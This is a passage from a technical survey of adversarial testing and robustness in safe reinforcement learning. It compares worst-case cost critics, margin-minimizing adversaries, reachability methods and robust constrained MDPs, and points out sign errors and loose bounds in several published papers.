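To account for attacks at later steps, one can change what the critic learns. An ordinary cost critic satisfies the Bellman equation: the predicted cost of an action is the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the predicted cost of the next action, which the policy chooses from the true next state. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, a training method for constrained agents, replace that next action with the worst one that a false reading could produce. For a deterministic policy, the possible actions are

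$$\Omega(s, \pi) = \{a : \pi(\tilde{s}) = a \text{ for some } \tilde{s} \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } s\},$$

and the worst-case cost Bellman operator is

$$(\Gamma Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s', \pi)} Q(s', a')\right].$$

An operator here is a rule that turns one table of predictions into another. This one is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the same table from any starting point, and that table holds the highest cost that any attack within the bound can cause. With the paper's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds.

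The formula does not involve choosing false readings, so it requires no trained adversary and no extra experience. Liu and colleagues had already defined a very similar operator but used it only in their proofs, while Xu and colleagues use this one to train a network.

To compute $\Omega$, they pass the range of possible readings through the policy network one layer at a time and obtain a lower and an upper limit for each component of the action. These limits define a box that contains every action the adversary can cause, and usually some that it can't. If one false reading gives hard left steering and another gives full throttle, the box also contains both together, even if no single reading produces that combination. Taking the maximum over this larger set can overestimate the cost but not underestimate it, so any error is on the side of caution.

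The operator also leaves out temporal coupling, the feature that gives *TCRL* its name. In the paper's threat model, each perturbation can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount, and this limit grows over time. The operator instead allows any perturbation within $\varepsilon$ at every step. Its estimate therefore covers coupled attacks that stay within $\varepsilon$, but it may be too pessimistic about them.

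### A minimum where the maximum should be

The formula that Xu and colleagues give for training the critic doesn't match their operator. The critic's target is

$$\underline{c}_t = c_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \Omega(s_{t+1}, \pi)} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

with a minimum. Suppose that in the next state a false reading can make the car brake, with a predicted cost of 0, or accelerate, with a predicted cost of 20. The operator passes 20 back to the current state and the published target passes back 0. With a cost limit of 5, a policy trained on the target would count as safe in exactly the situation that the method is meant to catch. The paper does take a maximum when it turns the critic into the value that the constraint limits, so the method as printed assumes the worst at the first step and the best at all later ones.

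The appendix proof also uses a minimum throughout. It is still valid, because the minimum and the maximum both give contractions, but it proves convergence to the lowest cost an adversary can cause.

The minimum probably comes from the paper by Liang and colleagues, which uses the same operator, action set and loss for reward. It is correct there because the worst case for reward is the lowest value. Xu and colleagues also state in their appendix that the enlarged action set gives a "lower bound" on the worst-case value. That is true for reward with a minimum, but for cost with a maximum the set gives an upper bound. The error may well be only in the text, since the pseudocode selects the "worst action" for the next state, and the lower costs that the paper reports under attack would be surprising if the critic had learned a best case. An implementation based on the formulas should use the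 maximum.

### How much cost can a false reading add?

Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the damage, which hold for every observation adversary within $\varepsilon$. They assume that the policy is smooth, in the sense that

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right] \le L\, \|\tilde{s} - s\|_p.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and runs from 0 to 1. Let $C_m$ be the largest cost of a single step and $p_s$ the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. Theorem 2 covers an attack on one step only, after which the agent has true readings again. The extra expected cost is at most

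$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof multiplies two bounds. The false reading can shift the action probabilities by at most $2L\varepsilon$ in total, and the bracketed term is the highest constraint cost any action can lead to, counting a possible violation now and a violation at every later step.

The paper's *Car-Circle* task has $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.995$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a cost limit of 5. The paper doesn't give $L$, so this example assumes $L = 1$, which describes a fairly smooth policy. If the action is a single normally distributed number, the worst false reading shifts its mean by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The bound for one false reading is then $0.1 \times (p_s + 199)$, or about 20, which is four times the cost limit. It barely depends on $p_s$, falling from 20.0 in a state where a violation is certain to 19.9 in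 one where it is impossible. Liu and colleagues read the $p_s$ term as a reason for a safe policy to keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the formula gives it almost no support at this discount factor.

Theorem 3 covers attacks at every step:

$$J_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le d + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

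With the same numbers and $\max_s p_s = 1$, the right-hand side is about 163,000, but the discounted cost can never exceed 200 at this discount factor. The theorem is true but uninformative here, and the bound becomes useful only when $L\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.0012, roughly a fortieth of its value in this example. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the extra cost goes to zero as $L$ or $\varepsilon$ does. This shows that the bounds are exact when $L$ or $\varepsilon$ is zero, but it does not show that they are close at other values.

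Much of the excess comes from the proof. A false reading can add at most the one-step bound at each step, and the discounted sum of these additions is $20/(1-0.995) = 4{,}000$. Zhang and colleagues prove a nearly identical bound, 3,980, on lost reward if the largest one-step reward is 1. Even 4,000 is twenty times the possible maximum. In the experiment, the cost-maximizing search raised the average cost on *Car-Circle* from 1.3 to 38.6.

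A deterministic policy has no finite $L$, and so no bound, unless it always takes the same action. This is because two different actions chosen with certainty have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to each action, so that the distributions of nearby actions overlap.

### Training a policy to be unsafe

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) presents AdvEx-RL, in which the adversary controls the robot directly. There is no agent to mislead, so the method needs no perturbation or $\varepsilon$. The adversary learns by trial and error to accumulate as much cost as it can. It is trained with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour, so the adversary keeps exploring ways to fail.

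Training also produces a critic $Q^{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)$, which predicts the cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the adversary then takes over. Rahman and colleagues use this critic to decide when to override a task policy trained separately for reward. The task policy proposes an action at each step, and if $Q^{\mathrm{adv}}$ for that action is above a threshold, a rescue policy chooses the action instead.

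In Rahman and colleagues' setting, an episode ends at the first violation, so the critic's value reflects how soon the adversary could cause one. If a violation costs 1 and we ignore the bonus for varied behaviour, a violation that the adversary can cause $k$ steps later is worth $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.75, the alarm goes off when the adversary could cause a violation within two further steps, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.9^3 = 0.73$. This happens even if the task policy would avoid the violation. Rahman and colleagues set the threshold separately for each environment with a sensitivity test.

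The rescue policy learns to behave unlike the adversary, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the rescue policy favours actions that the adversary would rarely take. Increasing this divergence doesn't always reduce the probability of a violation, although the paper's Theorem 1 states that it does. In a corridor with a wall on each side, if the adversary always steers left, a policy that always steers right diverges from it as much as possible but hits the other wall. The bonus for varied behaviour helps by encouraging the adversary to steer into both walls, but the usual form of soft actor-critic draws actions from a single bell curve, which can't concentrate on left and right at once.

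Rahman and colleagues therefore add a second term, which penalizes actions with a high predicted cost. The prediction assumes that the rescue policy acts first and the adversary then takes over, so the rescue policy learns to reach states from which even the adversary would need time to do harm. In the corridor, this term keeps the robot off the right-hand wall. The combined objective also has a sign problem. The divergence subtracts the logarithm of the adversary's action probability, but the objective as printed adds it, which would reward the rescue policy for imitating the adversary.

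Three assumptions support the theory, and they are not equally plausible.

Assumption 1 is that if a safe state has an unsafe neighbour, some available action has a nonzero probability of leading there. This is true by definition if "neighbour" means a state reachable in one step. If it means a state nearby in space, the assumption can fail, since a car moving quickly away from a wall can't hit that wall on the next step. This failure is harmless because no action available in the safe state leads to the unsafe one.

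Assumption 2 is that the adversary has explored enough to be optimal, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. If the adversary never found a particular hazard, $Q^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is too low there, so the alarm does not trigger and nothing leads the rescue policy to avoid the place. A change in the robot's surroundings after training can have the same effect, although Rahman and colleagues report good safety scores in tests with altered dynamics.

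According to Assumption 3, every state has an action that can lead to a safe state. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, every action ends in a crash, and an alarm that looks only a few steps ahead will go off too late. The assumption is also weak because it requires only a nonzero probability of reaching a safe state. A rescue policy that stays safe with probability 0.9 at each step stays safe for 20 steps only 12% of the time. The method needs a set of states from which the rescue policy can stay safe indefinitely, and an alarm that goes off before the robot leaves that set.

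### What each design has to know

A tester can be unable to use an adversary because they lack the information it needs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the information they need. It lists the searches of Liu and colleagues as needing the victim policy's gradients, its critics and unlimited queries to it, but no written safety specification. A tester without the victim's critics can train a new one if they can run the policy and record its costs, as Zhang and colleagues did for reward.

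| Design | Access to the agent's policy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Critic search (Liu and colleagues) | Full, including gradients | A cost critic; the true state at every step |
| Worst-case critic (Xu and colleagues) | Full, to bound its outputs | Recorded steps with their costs |
| Adversary as a policy (Rahman and colleagues) | None | A simulator in which the adversary can fail freely; the cost signal; a threshold |
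| Attack from demonstrations (Fan and colleagues) | None | 20 recorded safe episodes; a copy of the task environment; the true observation at every step |

The last design also works without the cost signal. Fan and colleagues' attacker infers a constraint by comparing the safe recordings with the behaviour of its own learner, then uses that learner instead of the real policy to search for false readings. The inferred constraint may not match the real one, so a failed attack may have targeted the wrong boundary.

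## How does an adversary rewarded for approaching unsafe states work?

The cost signal is zero until the agent breaks a constraint. A car that passes a wall at 80 centimetres and one that passes it at 3 centimetres both have a cost of 0, so a cost-maximizing adversary has no reason to prefer either outcome. A margin-minimizing adversary instead tries to reduce the safety margin $h$. If $h$ is the distance to the wall, it shrinks as the car gets closer, so the adversary can tell that a push is working before the car breaks a constraint.

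### The lowest margin on a trajectory

Li and colleagues score a whole trajectory by its most dangerous moment. In their notation $x$ is the state, $u$ the agent's action and $a$ the adversary's action, and the value of a trajectory is

$$\min_{t \ge 0} h(x_t).$$

If this number is at least zero, the trajectory meets the stepwise standard of safety. The big difference from cost is that nothing is added up.

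Suppose a drone flies beside a no-fly zone. Its margin is its distance from the boundary in metres, negative when it is inside, and it incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside. Five different gusts (with invented numbers) lead to five flights:

| Flight | Lowest margin | Steps inside the zone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief touch | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
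| Long graze | −0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Deep breach | −2.0 | 1 | 1 |

The wide pass and the near miss both have zero cost, so only the margin distinguishes them. An adversary that has found only those two gusts so far can use the margin to learn that the near miss is more promising to explore further.

The two objectives rank the long graze and the deep breach in opposite order. The cost-maximizing adversary gets 20 times as much reward from the long graze as from the deep breach. The margin-minimizing adversary gets more from the deep breach, and it gets the same reward from the long graze as from the brief touch. Both the long graze and the deep breach violate stepwise safety, but only the long graze violates a total cost limit of 5. A tester who uses a margin-minimizing adversary on a policy trained to respect a limit on total cost may therefore find brief, deep breaches that the limit allows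 and miss long, shallow ones that it forbids.

Which ranking is correct depends on why the zone exists. Depth probably matters more if the zone surrounds a runway, and duration if the concern is noise over a hospital. A designer can also make cost proportional to depth, so that a step at margin −0.1 costs 0.1. The long graze and the deep breach then both cost 2.0, so the cost-maximizing adversary gets the same reward for either.

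### Learning the lowest margin

To train with this objective, one needs a critic that predicts the lowest future margin from the current state and actions. The lowest margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the lowest margin on the rest of it, whichever is smaller. With $x'$ for the next state and $u'$, $a'$ for the actions taken there,

$$Q_h(x,u,a) = \min\{h(x),\; Q_h(x',u',a')\}.$$

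This is true, but it doesn't determine the answer. For a drone that hovers for ever at a margin of 1, the equation becomes $Q_h = \min\{1, Q_h\}$, and every number up to 1 satisfies it. A critic that starts at −5 would stay at −5. Li and colleagues therefore mix in a little of the current margin, using a discount factor $\gamma$ that they keep separate from the one for reward:

$$Q_h(x,u,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \min\{h(x),\; Q_h(x',u',a')\}.$$

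For the hovering drone, the only solution is now 1. The update is also a contraction, like the worst-case cost operator of Xu and colleagues. When we apply it to two tables of predictions and compare the results, the term $(1-\gamma)h(x)$ cancels, taking the minimum with the same $h(x)$ can't widen the gap, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on keeping humanoid robots safe, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. It writes the equation with the signs reversed, so high values mean danger.

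However, the discount makes the critic overestimate the lowest future margin. Suppose the drone's margin is 1 for ten steps, then −0.1 when an obstacle swings into its path, and then high again. The true lowest margin is −0.1. Working backwards through the discounted equation gives a value at the start of $1 - 1.1\gamma^{10}$, which is about $+0.005$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. This value is positive, so the state counts as safe even though the drone is ten steps from a certain violation. With $\gamma = 0.999$, this error occurs only when the violation is at least 96 steps away.

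The error always goes in this direction because the discounted value is never below the true lowest margin. Li and colleagues prove that the two agree as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and then assume that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that the usual discounted equations do not solve the problem, because some become contractions only by changing what the value means, while others keep the meaning but have no matching Bellman equation to learn from. It proposes an operator intended to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states where it is in the undiscounted problem.

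### The game over the margin

The agent wants the lowest margin to be high and the adversary wants it to be low, so this is a zero-sum game like that of Pinto and colleagues, with the lowest margin in place of total reward. If both sides play as well as possible, the undiscounted value satisfies

$$Q_h^*(x,u,a) = \min\left\{h(x),\; \max_{u'} \min_{a'} Q_h^*(x',u',a')\right\}.$$

In DRAC, the training method of Li and colleagues, a "safety policy" and a safety adversary learn from the same critic. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of recorded transitions and moves the critic towards the discounted target. It then adjusts the policy to raise the critic's prediction and the adversary to lower it.

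The order of the maximum and the minimum lets the adversary choose its action after the agent does. However, DRAC's adversary network receives only the state, not the agent's action. In principle, this does not weaken the adversary against the safety policy, because that policy is deterministic, so the state determines the agent's action.

However, DRAC also trains a separate task policy to earn reward, and it uses the same safety adversary to check whether the task policy's actions are safe. In a narrow corridor, if the safety policy steers slightly left, the most dangerous push is to the left. If the task policy steers right in the same state, the most dangerous push is to the right, but the check still uses the push to the left, which would steady the robot. Li and colleagues don't discuss this, and it is unclear how much it matters in practice.

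In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in their own method and fix it in two ways. First, their adversary takes the agent's action as an input. Second, after the main training, they train the adversary further against many controllers saved from earlier stages of several training runs, so that it responds well to actions the final controller would never choose.

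### States that are safe now and already lost

A state can satisfy the constraint even when a violation is already unavoidable. Suppose the car that needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second is heading towards a wall, and the margin is its distance to the wall. If an adversary weakens its braking from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, as a tailwind or a downhill slope would, the stopping distance grows to 75 metres, so a car closer than that will hit the wall.

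| Distance to the wall | Margin now | Outcome with full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 80 | Stops in time whatever the adversary does |
| 60 m | 60 | Stops in calm conditions, hits the wall against the adversary |
| 40 m | 40 | Hits the wall even in calm conditions |

Li and colleagues call the set of all states with $h(x) \ge 0$ the constraint set, and all three cars are in it. Only the car at 80 metres is in the robust invariant set, where some policy can stay safe against every allowed disturbance. Formally, a state is in the largest such set if

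$$\max_u \min_a Q_h^*(x,u,a) \ge 0.$$

For the car, this value is the distance to the wall minus the worst-case stopping distance. At 60 metres from the wall, the current margin is 60 but the value is −15. Even with the best braking, the car would need 15 metres more than it has to stop under the worst disturbance.

Inside the set, the agent must at each step avoid any action for which the worst disturbance makes $Q_h^*$ negative. Li and colleagues prove that an agent that follows this rule never leaves the set. Outside the set, no policy can guarantee safety, and their agent gives up on reward and tries to keep the violation small.

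The robust invariant set depends on how strong the adversary is. If the disturbance could cancel the brakes completely, no policy could stop a car moving towards the wall, whatever its distance, and the set would contain only cars that were standing still or driving away. A violation that starts from a state outside the set is no evidence against the policy, because every policy would have failed there. To count violations fairly, a tester has to start episodes inside the set, or at least estimate how many starting states lie outside it.

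### From reachability analysis to trained adversaries

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes which states a system can be forced into. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Mitchell and colleagues (2005) with this approach to finding the safe set, and describes the robust version as a game in which the controller maximizes the lowest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. The classical method solves the game on a grid of states. In one experiment, the grid for a car with five state variables had about 91 million cells. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells, and in practice the method is limited to about six variables. The half-cheetah has 17, so a grid with ten points per variable would need $10^{17}$ cells.

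Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the grid with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up payoffs over time, but their payoff was a minimum over time, so they used the discounted equation above, without the adversary. They checked the results against exact solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

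*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) added the second player. It trains a controller and a disturbance together, updating the disturbance several times for each controller update to keep it close to the best response. It also keeps a leaderboard of earlier disturbances and draws the controller's opponent from it, because a controller trained only against the latest disturbance may overfit to it.

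DRAC's critic starts from the margin of the current state, while the critic in *ISAACS* starts from the margin of the next one. This small difference matters once the agent is already in an unsafe state. Suppose a car is 2 metres off the road and can either drive back or stay where it is. The lowest margin from the current state on is −2 in both cases, so DRAC's critic gives both actions the same value. The *ISAACS* critic gives driving back a higher value because the next state is already better. Under DRAC's formula, the agent therefore has a reason not to go further off the road but no reason to return to it, and the adversary gains nothing by keeping the car there.

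Hsu and colleagues chose a car with five state variables so they could compare the learned players with the grid solution. The learned disturbance was good but not a true worst case. On the slice of the state space they plotted, it didn't make their controller fail in 12% of the states where the worst disturbance does. They point out that a poor controller makes the safety estimate too cautious, whereas a poor adversary makes an unsafe state look safe.

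They therefore don't rely on the learned adversary at run time. They use the learned controller as a backup and compute the whole region the car could reach under any allowed disturbance. The backup takes over whenever that region touches an obstacle. With a 50-step look-ahead, this kept the car safe in all their test runs. A version that checked only the learned disturbance kept it safe in 99% of runs, and a version that relied on the sign of the critic kept it safe in 94%.

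Later work has tried to make training more reliable. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related scheme converges if training starts close enough to an equilibrium. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a drawback of these methods is that accounting for disturbances requires learning an additional model or disturbance policy.

Oh and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary pushes the torso at any point, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 newtons, and the robot fails if any monitored corner of its torso comes within 10 centimetres of the ground. Their filter changes the task policy's action as little as possible while limiting the fraction of the safety value that can be lost in one step, taking the adversary's response into account. A 10% limit, for example, would let a value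 of 0.5 fall no lower than 0.45 in one step.

The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials. It stayed safe in 38% of trials with a filter that intervened only once the value reached zero, and in 16% with the task policy alone. The 100% result may not hold for other disturbances, because the test used the same learned disturbance that the filter uses in its predictions, and the accompanying theorem covers only disturbances close to it. Even against that disturbance, 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

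### Reversing a written specification

Some engineers state what a system must do in a formal language before they train anything. Signal temporal logic is one such language, for statements about measurements over time. It has an operator $G$ for "always" and an operator $F$ for "finally", meaning at some point. Every formula also has a robustness score, which is positive when the system satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. The rules for the score are short:

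- "Distance is greater than $r$" has the score distance minus $r$.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time.
- "Finally" takes the maximum over time.

The score of "always stay safe" is therefore the lowest safety margin on the trajectory, which is the value that Li and colleagues use.

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into an attack by reversing the safety requirement. If $\varphi_c$ is the statement that the system is safe at a given moment, the agent's requirement is $G\varphi_c$ and the adversary's is $F\neg\varphi_c$, "at some point, be unsafe". By the rules above, the adversary's score is

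$$\max_t \left(-h(x_t)\right) = -\min_t h(x_t).$$

An adversary that maximizes this score minimizes the lowest margin, so the reversed specification is a margin-minimizing objective in another notation.

The attack then runs in two stages. The adversary's policy first chooses a target action for the agent. A gradient search then looks for a false reading, within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, that brings the agent's action as close as possible to the target. If the attacker can't see the agent's policy, the search uses a substitute policy trained by the attacker. The false readings must also not lower the agent's score for reaching the goal, since a monitor might notice the drop. Every version of the attack requires the attacker to know the specification. Jiang and colleagues' attacks caused more violations than attacks that lower reward on all four of their benchmarks.

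They explain that a reward-lowering attack targets the wrong part of the specification. The agent's reward is the smaller of two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for staying safe. Before the agent reaches the goal, the goal score is negative and the safety score is positive, so the reward equals the goal score. Lowering the reward therefore means keeping the agent away from the goal.

That argument has a gap, because an attack could lower the safety score until it became the smaller of the two. In their navigation task, this can't happen for most of the journey. The goal score is the goal's radius minus the robot's closest distance to the goal so far, and the safety score is the distance to the centre of the nearest hazard minus the hazard's radius. The safety score is therefore never lower than minus the hazard's radius. The goal score is below that limit until the robot's distance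 to the goal first falls to the sum of the two radii, so driving into a hazard before then doesn't reduce the reward. Closer to the goal, an attack could lower the reward by causing a violation.

### Putting the constraint first

Model predictive control repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model of the system and picks the inputs that minimize a control objective, usually the squared distance from a target state. An attacker who takes over such a controller can maximize the same objective instead, which is close to what a reward-minimizing adversary does. Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues (2025), in *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks*, argue that this can miss inputs that break a constraint but don't maximize the objective, and their attacker prioritizes constraint violations.

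The attacker can choose which limits to break and by how much. It does this with slack variables, which measure how far each state may exceed its limit, and a weight for each one. It puts low weights on the constraints it is willing to break and high weights on the rest. Natural disturbances now work against the attacker, so its plan has to succeed even under the wind that hinders it most.

Siyyal and colleagues state that requiring a slack variable to be at least 1 forces a violation of at least one unit, but their inequality as printed doesn't ensure this. A larger slack variable only widens the limit, so the state can stay inside the original one.

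The paper's simplest example is also weaker than it looks. The system has a single state that must stay between −5 and 5, and each input moves the state by up to 1. The objective-maximizing attacker pushes the state up and ends with an objective of 50.4. The constraint-first attacker pushes it down and ends with 47.3, which the paper presents as a violation at a lower objective. If the objective is the square of the state, the attackers finish at about 7.1 and −6.9, so both break the limit and the objective-maximizing one goes further past it. An example like the headwind, where the largest loss of performance is harmless, would have supported the argument better.

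### What a margin needs, and what a bad one does

Computing a margin requires knowing how far away the danger is, whereas a cost signal requires only a detector, such as a bumper that registers contact. Hsu and colleagues compute the margin from the known positions of the road edges and obstacles, and Jiang and colleagues' attacker gets it from the specification. Where there is no natural distance, as with a vase that is either broken or not, the designer has to invent one.

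A designer could set the margin to 1 in every safe state and −1 in every unsafe one. The sign would still be correct, but the near miss would again score the same as the wide pass. Discounting preserves a little information, since a certain violation $k$ steps away has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which is lower the sooner the violation comes. A near miss that never becomes a violation still scores 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 69 or more steps from a certain violation also has a positive value, so the critic would classify it as safe.

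The most serious mistake is to define a margin that reaches zero at the wrong point. The road in *ISAACS* extends 0.6 metres to each side of its centre line, and the car is 0.2 metres wide. If the car drives straight with its middle 0.55 metres from the centre line, a margin measured from its middle is +0.05, even though its edge is already 0.05 metres off the road. *ISAACS* avoids this by measuring from the car's whole outline. If an adversary minimized the margin measured from the middle, many real violations would be counted as near misses.

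If the margin is zero in the right place, its scale does not affect the true robust invariant set, which depends only on whether the lowest margin is negative. The scale does affect the discounted critic and the adversary's choices. With several constraints, the margin is usually the smallest of the individual margins, which may be in different units. *ISAACS* compares distances in metres with a heading angle in radians. For a car on the centre line with no obstacles nearby, the angle becomes the smallest term only when the car has turned about 85 of the permitted 90 degrees. If the angle were in degrees, it would become the smallest term only in the last tenth of a degree, and until then an adversary would get no signal from turning the car.

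Rewarding the adversary based only on the smallest margin can also leave it with no incentive to approach other dangers. Even when the car is perfectly centred on this road, its margin to the road's edge is only 0.5. If a push brings the centred car from 3 metres to 0.6 metres from an obstacle, the smallest margin stays the same, so the adversary gets no extra reward for that push until the obstacle is closer than the edge.

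Li and colleagues define the value of a pair of policies as the lowest margin on any trajectory that could occur, however unlikely, and they assume a system without random effects. When outcomes are random, a critic trained on sampled outcomes learns an average rather than the lowest margin. If an action leads to a margin of 1 with probability 0.99 and of −1 with probability 0.01, the average is 0.98, and the action looks almost perfectly safe.

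## Should the reward and the constraint each have their own worst case?

A cost-maximizing or margin-minimizing adversary disturbs one simulator step by step. Other researchers assume that the simulator itself may be wrong. The designer specifies a set of transition functions that the real world might have and looks for a policy that does well under all of them. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treat this as a game in which an opponent picks the transition function. In a task with a safety constraint, this opponent also needs an objective, which could be to minimize the reward or to maximize the cost.

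### A set of possible worlds

Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of possible transition functions, called the uncertainty set, and $J_r(\pi, P)$ and $J_c(\pi, P)$ for the reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in the world with transition function $P$. The robust constrained Markov decision process is the problem

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d.$$

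A policy must stay within the cost limit in every world in the set. Among the policies that do, the best one has the highest worst-case reward.

The set can come from data. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, estimate the probabilities of the next state from $n$ recorded transitions for each pair of state and action. They then allow every distribution within a total distance $\psi$ of the estimate, where

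$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and a probability $\delta$ that the true world lies outside the set. With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 transitions per pair and $\delta = 0.05$, $\psi$ is about 0.52. The distance counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the opponent can shift about 0.26 of the probability to the worst next state at every step.

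This set is rectangular, which means the opponent's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other. If the floor must be either wet everywhere or sticky everywhere, the set is not rectangular. The rectangular version would also allow a floor that is wet in the bends and sticky on the straights. That can make the policy too cautious, but it lets an algorithm find the worst case one state at a time. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that, without any structure in the set, computing the worst case of even a single fixed policy is NP-hard.

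### Two floors

Suppose a delivery robot will work on a floor that is either sticky or wet, and nobody knows which. It can drive fast or carefully, and its cost limit is 5, a number invented for this example.

| Policy | Sticky floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Reward 60, cost 0 | Reward 90, cost 12 |
| Careful | Reward 45, cost 0 | Reward 70, cost 3 |

When a single worst case is chosen by reward, the algorithm finds the world with the lowest reward and checks the constraint in that same world. For the fast policy, this is the sticky floor, where the cost is 0. The algorithm therefore approves the fast policy with a guaranteed reward of 60, but the cost is 12 if the floor is wet.

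With separate worst cases, the algorithm evaluates the reward on the sticky floor and the cost on the wet floor, as in the definition above. It rejects the fast policy and chooses the careful one, which guarantees a reward of at least 45 and a cost of at most 3.

The extra safety lowers the guaranteed reward by 15 points. If the floor is sticky, the robot gives up those points to avoid a danger that isn't there. Russel and colleagues object to separate worst cases for a different reason, that reward and constraint cost are "coupled together in reality". No floor gives the careful robot both a reward of 45 and a cost of 3. But this does no harm as long as the algorithm keeps the two numbers separate, because each is true of one of the floors and the designer wants both to hold.

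The objection matters once an algorithm combines the worst reward and the worst cost into one score. With a Lagrange multiplier of 2, the careful policy's worst reward minus twice its worst cost is $45 - 6 = 39$. A very slow policy with a reward of 43 and no cost on either floor would score higher, at 43. Yet the careful policy scores 45 on the sticky floor and 64 on the wet one, so it is better than the slow policy on both.

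The opponent can instead pick the single world that minimizes the Lagrangian $J_r - \lambda J_c$, so that the reward and cost come from the same floor. For the fast policy, that world is the sticky floor when $\lambda$ is below 2.5. The measured cost is then 0, so $\lambda$ falls to zero, as it did with the headwind, and the robot keeps driving fast.

Letting the policy adapt doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 3. The fast policy's worst floor is now the wet one, where its cost of 12 exceeds the limit of 5, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 3.75, the careful policy scores better. Its worst floor is the sticky one, where its cost is 0, so $\lambda$ falls. Training alternates between the policies around $\lambda = 3.75$, using the fast one 5/12 of the time. The average measured cost then equals the limit of 5, but on a wet floor this mixture has an average cost of $5/12 \times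 12 + 7/12 \times 3 = 6.75$.

### Which methods make which choice

Russel and colleagues state the problem with separate worst cases, then use one of the two worst-case worlds for both expectations, depending on whether the designer cares more about performance or the constraint. Their published algorithm chooses based on performance alone. Its signs are also inconsistent with the paper's objective, which is to minimize the performance signal. The algorithm picks the world where that signal is lowest and then updates the policy to increase it. These steps are right if the signal is a reward, but the same update then also increases the safety cost. Their only experiment, on ordering stock for a warehouse, reports returns but not constraint costs, so it can't show whether the constraint held.

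Bossens (2023) criticizes that method for protecting only one of the two signals and uses a single worst case for the Lagrangian instead. The paper, *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also presents a second method, which replaces the exact search for the worst world with a learned adversary that acts as the transition function. The adversary starts as a copy of the estimated world and gradually learns to lower reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while a penalty keeps it close to the estimate. Bossens argues that an agent that meets the worst world from the first episode may never learn the ordinary patterns of the task. In tests on stock ordering and safe navigation, the two changes combined performed best overall. Neither change removes the dependence on $\lambda$ in the floor example.

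Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the worst cases separate and require the constraint to hold in every world. They also show that earlier methods update the policy without accounting for the fact that its worst world may change as the policy does. Their method uses the true gradient of each worst case. They prove that it converges to a policy that small changes don't improve, though it may not be the best one.

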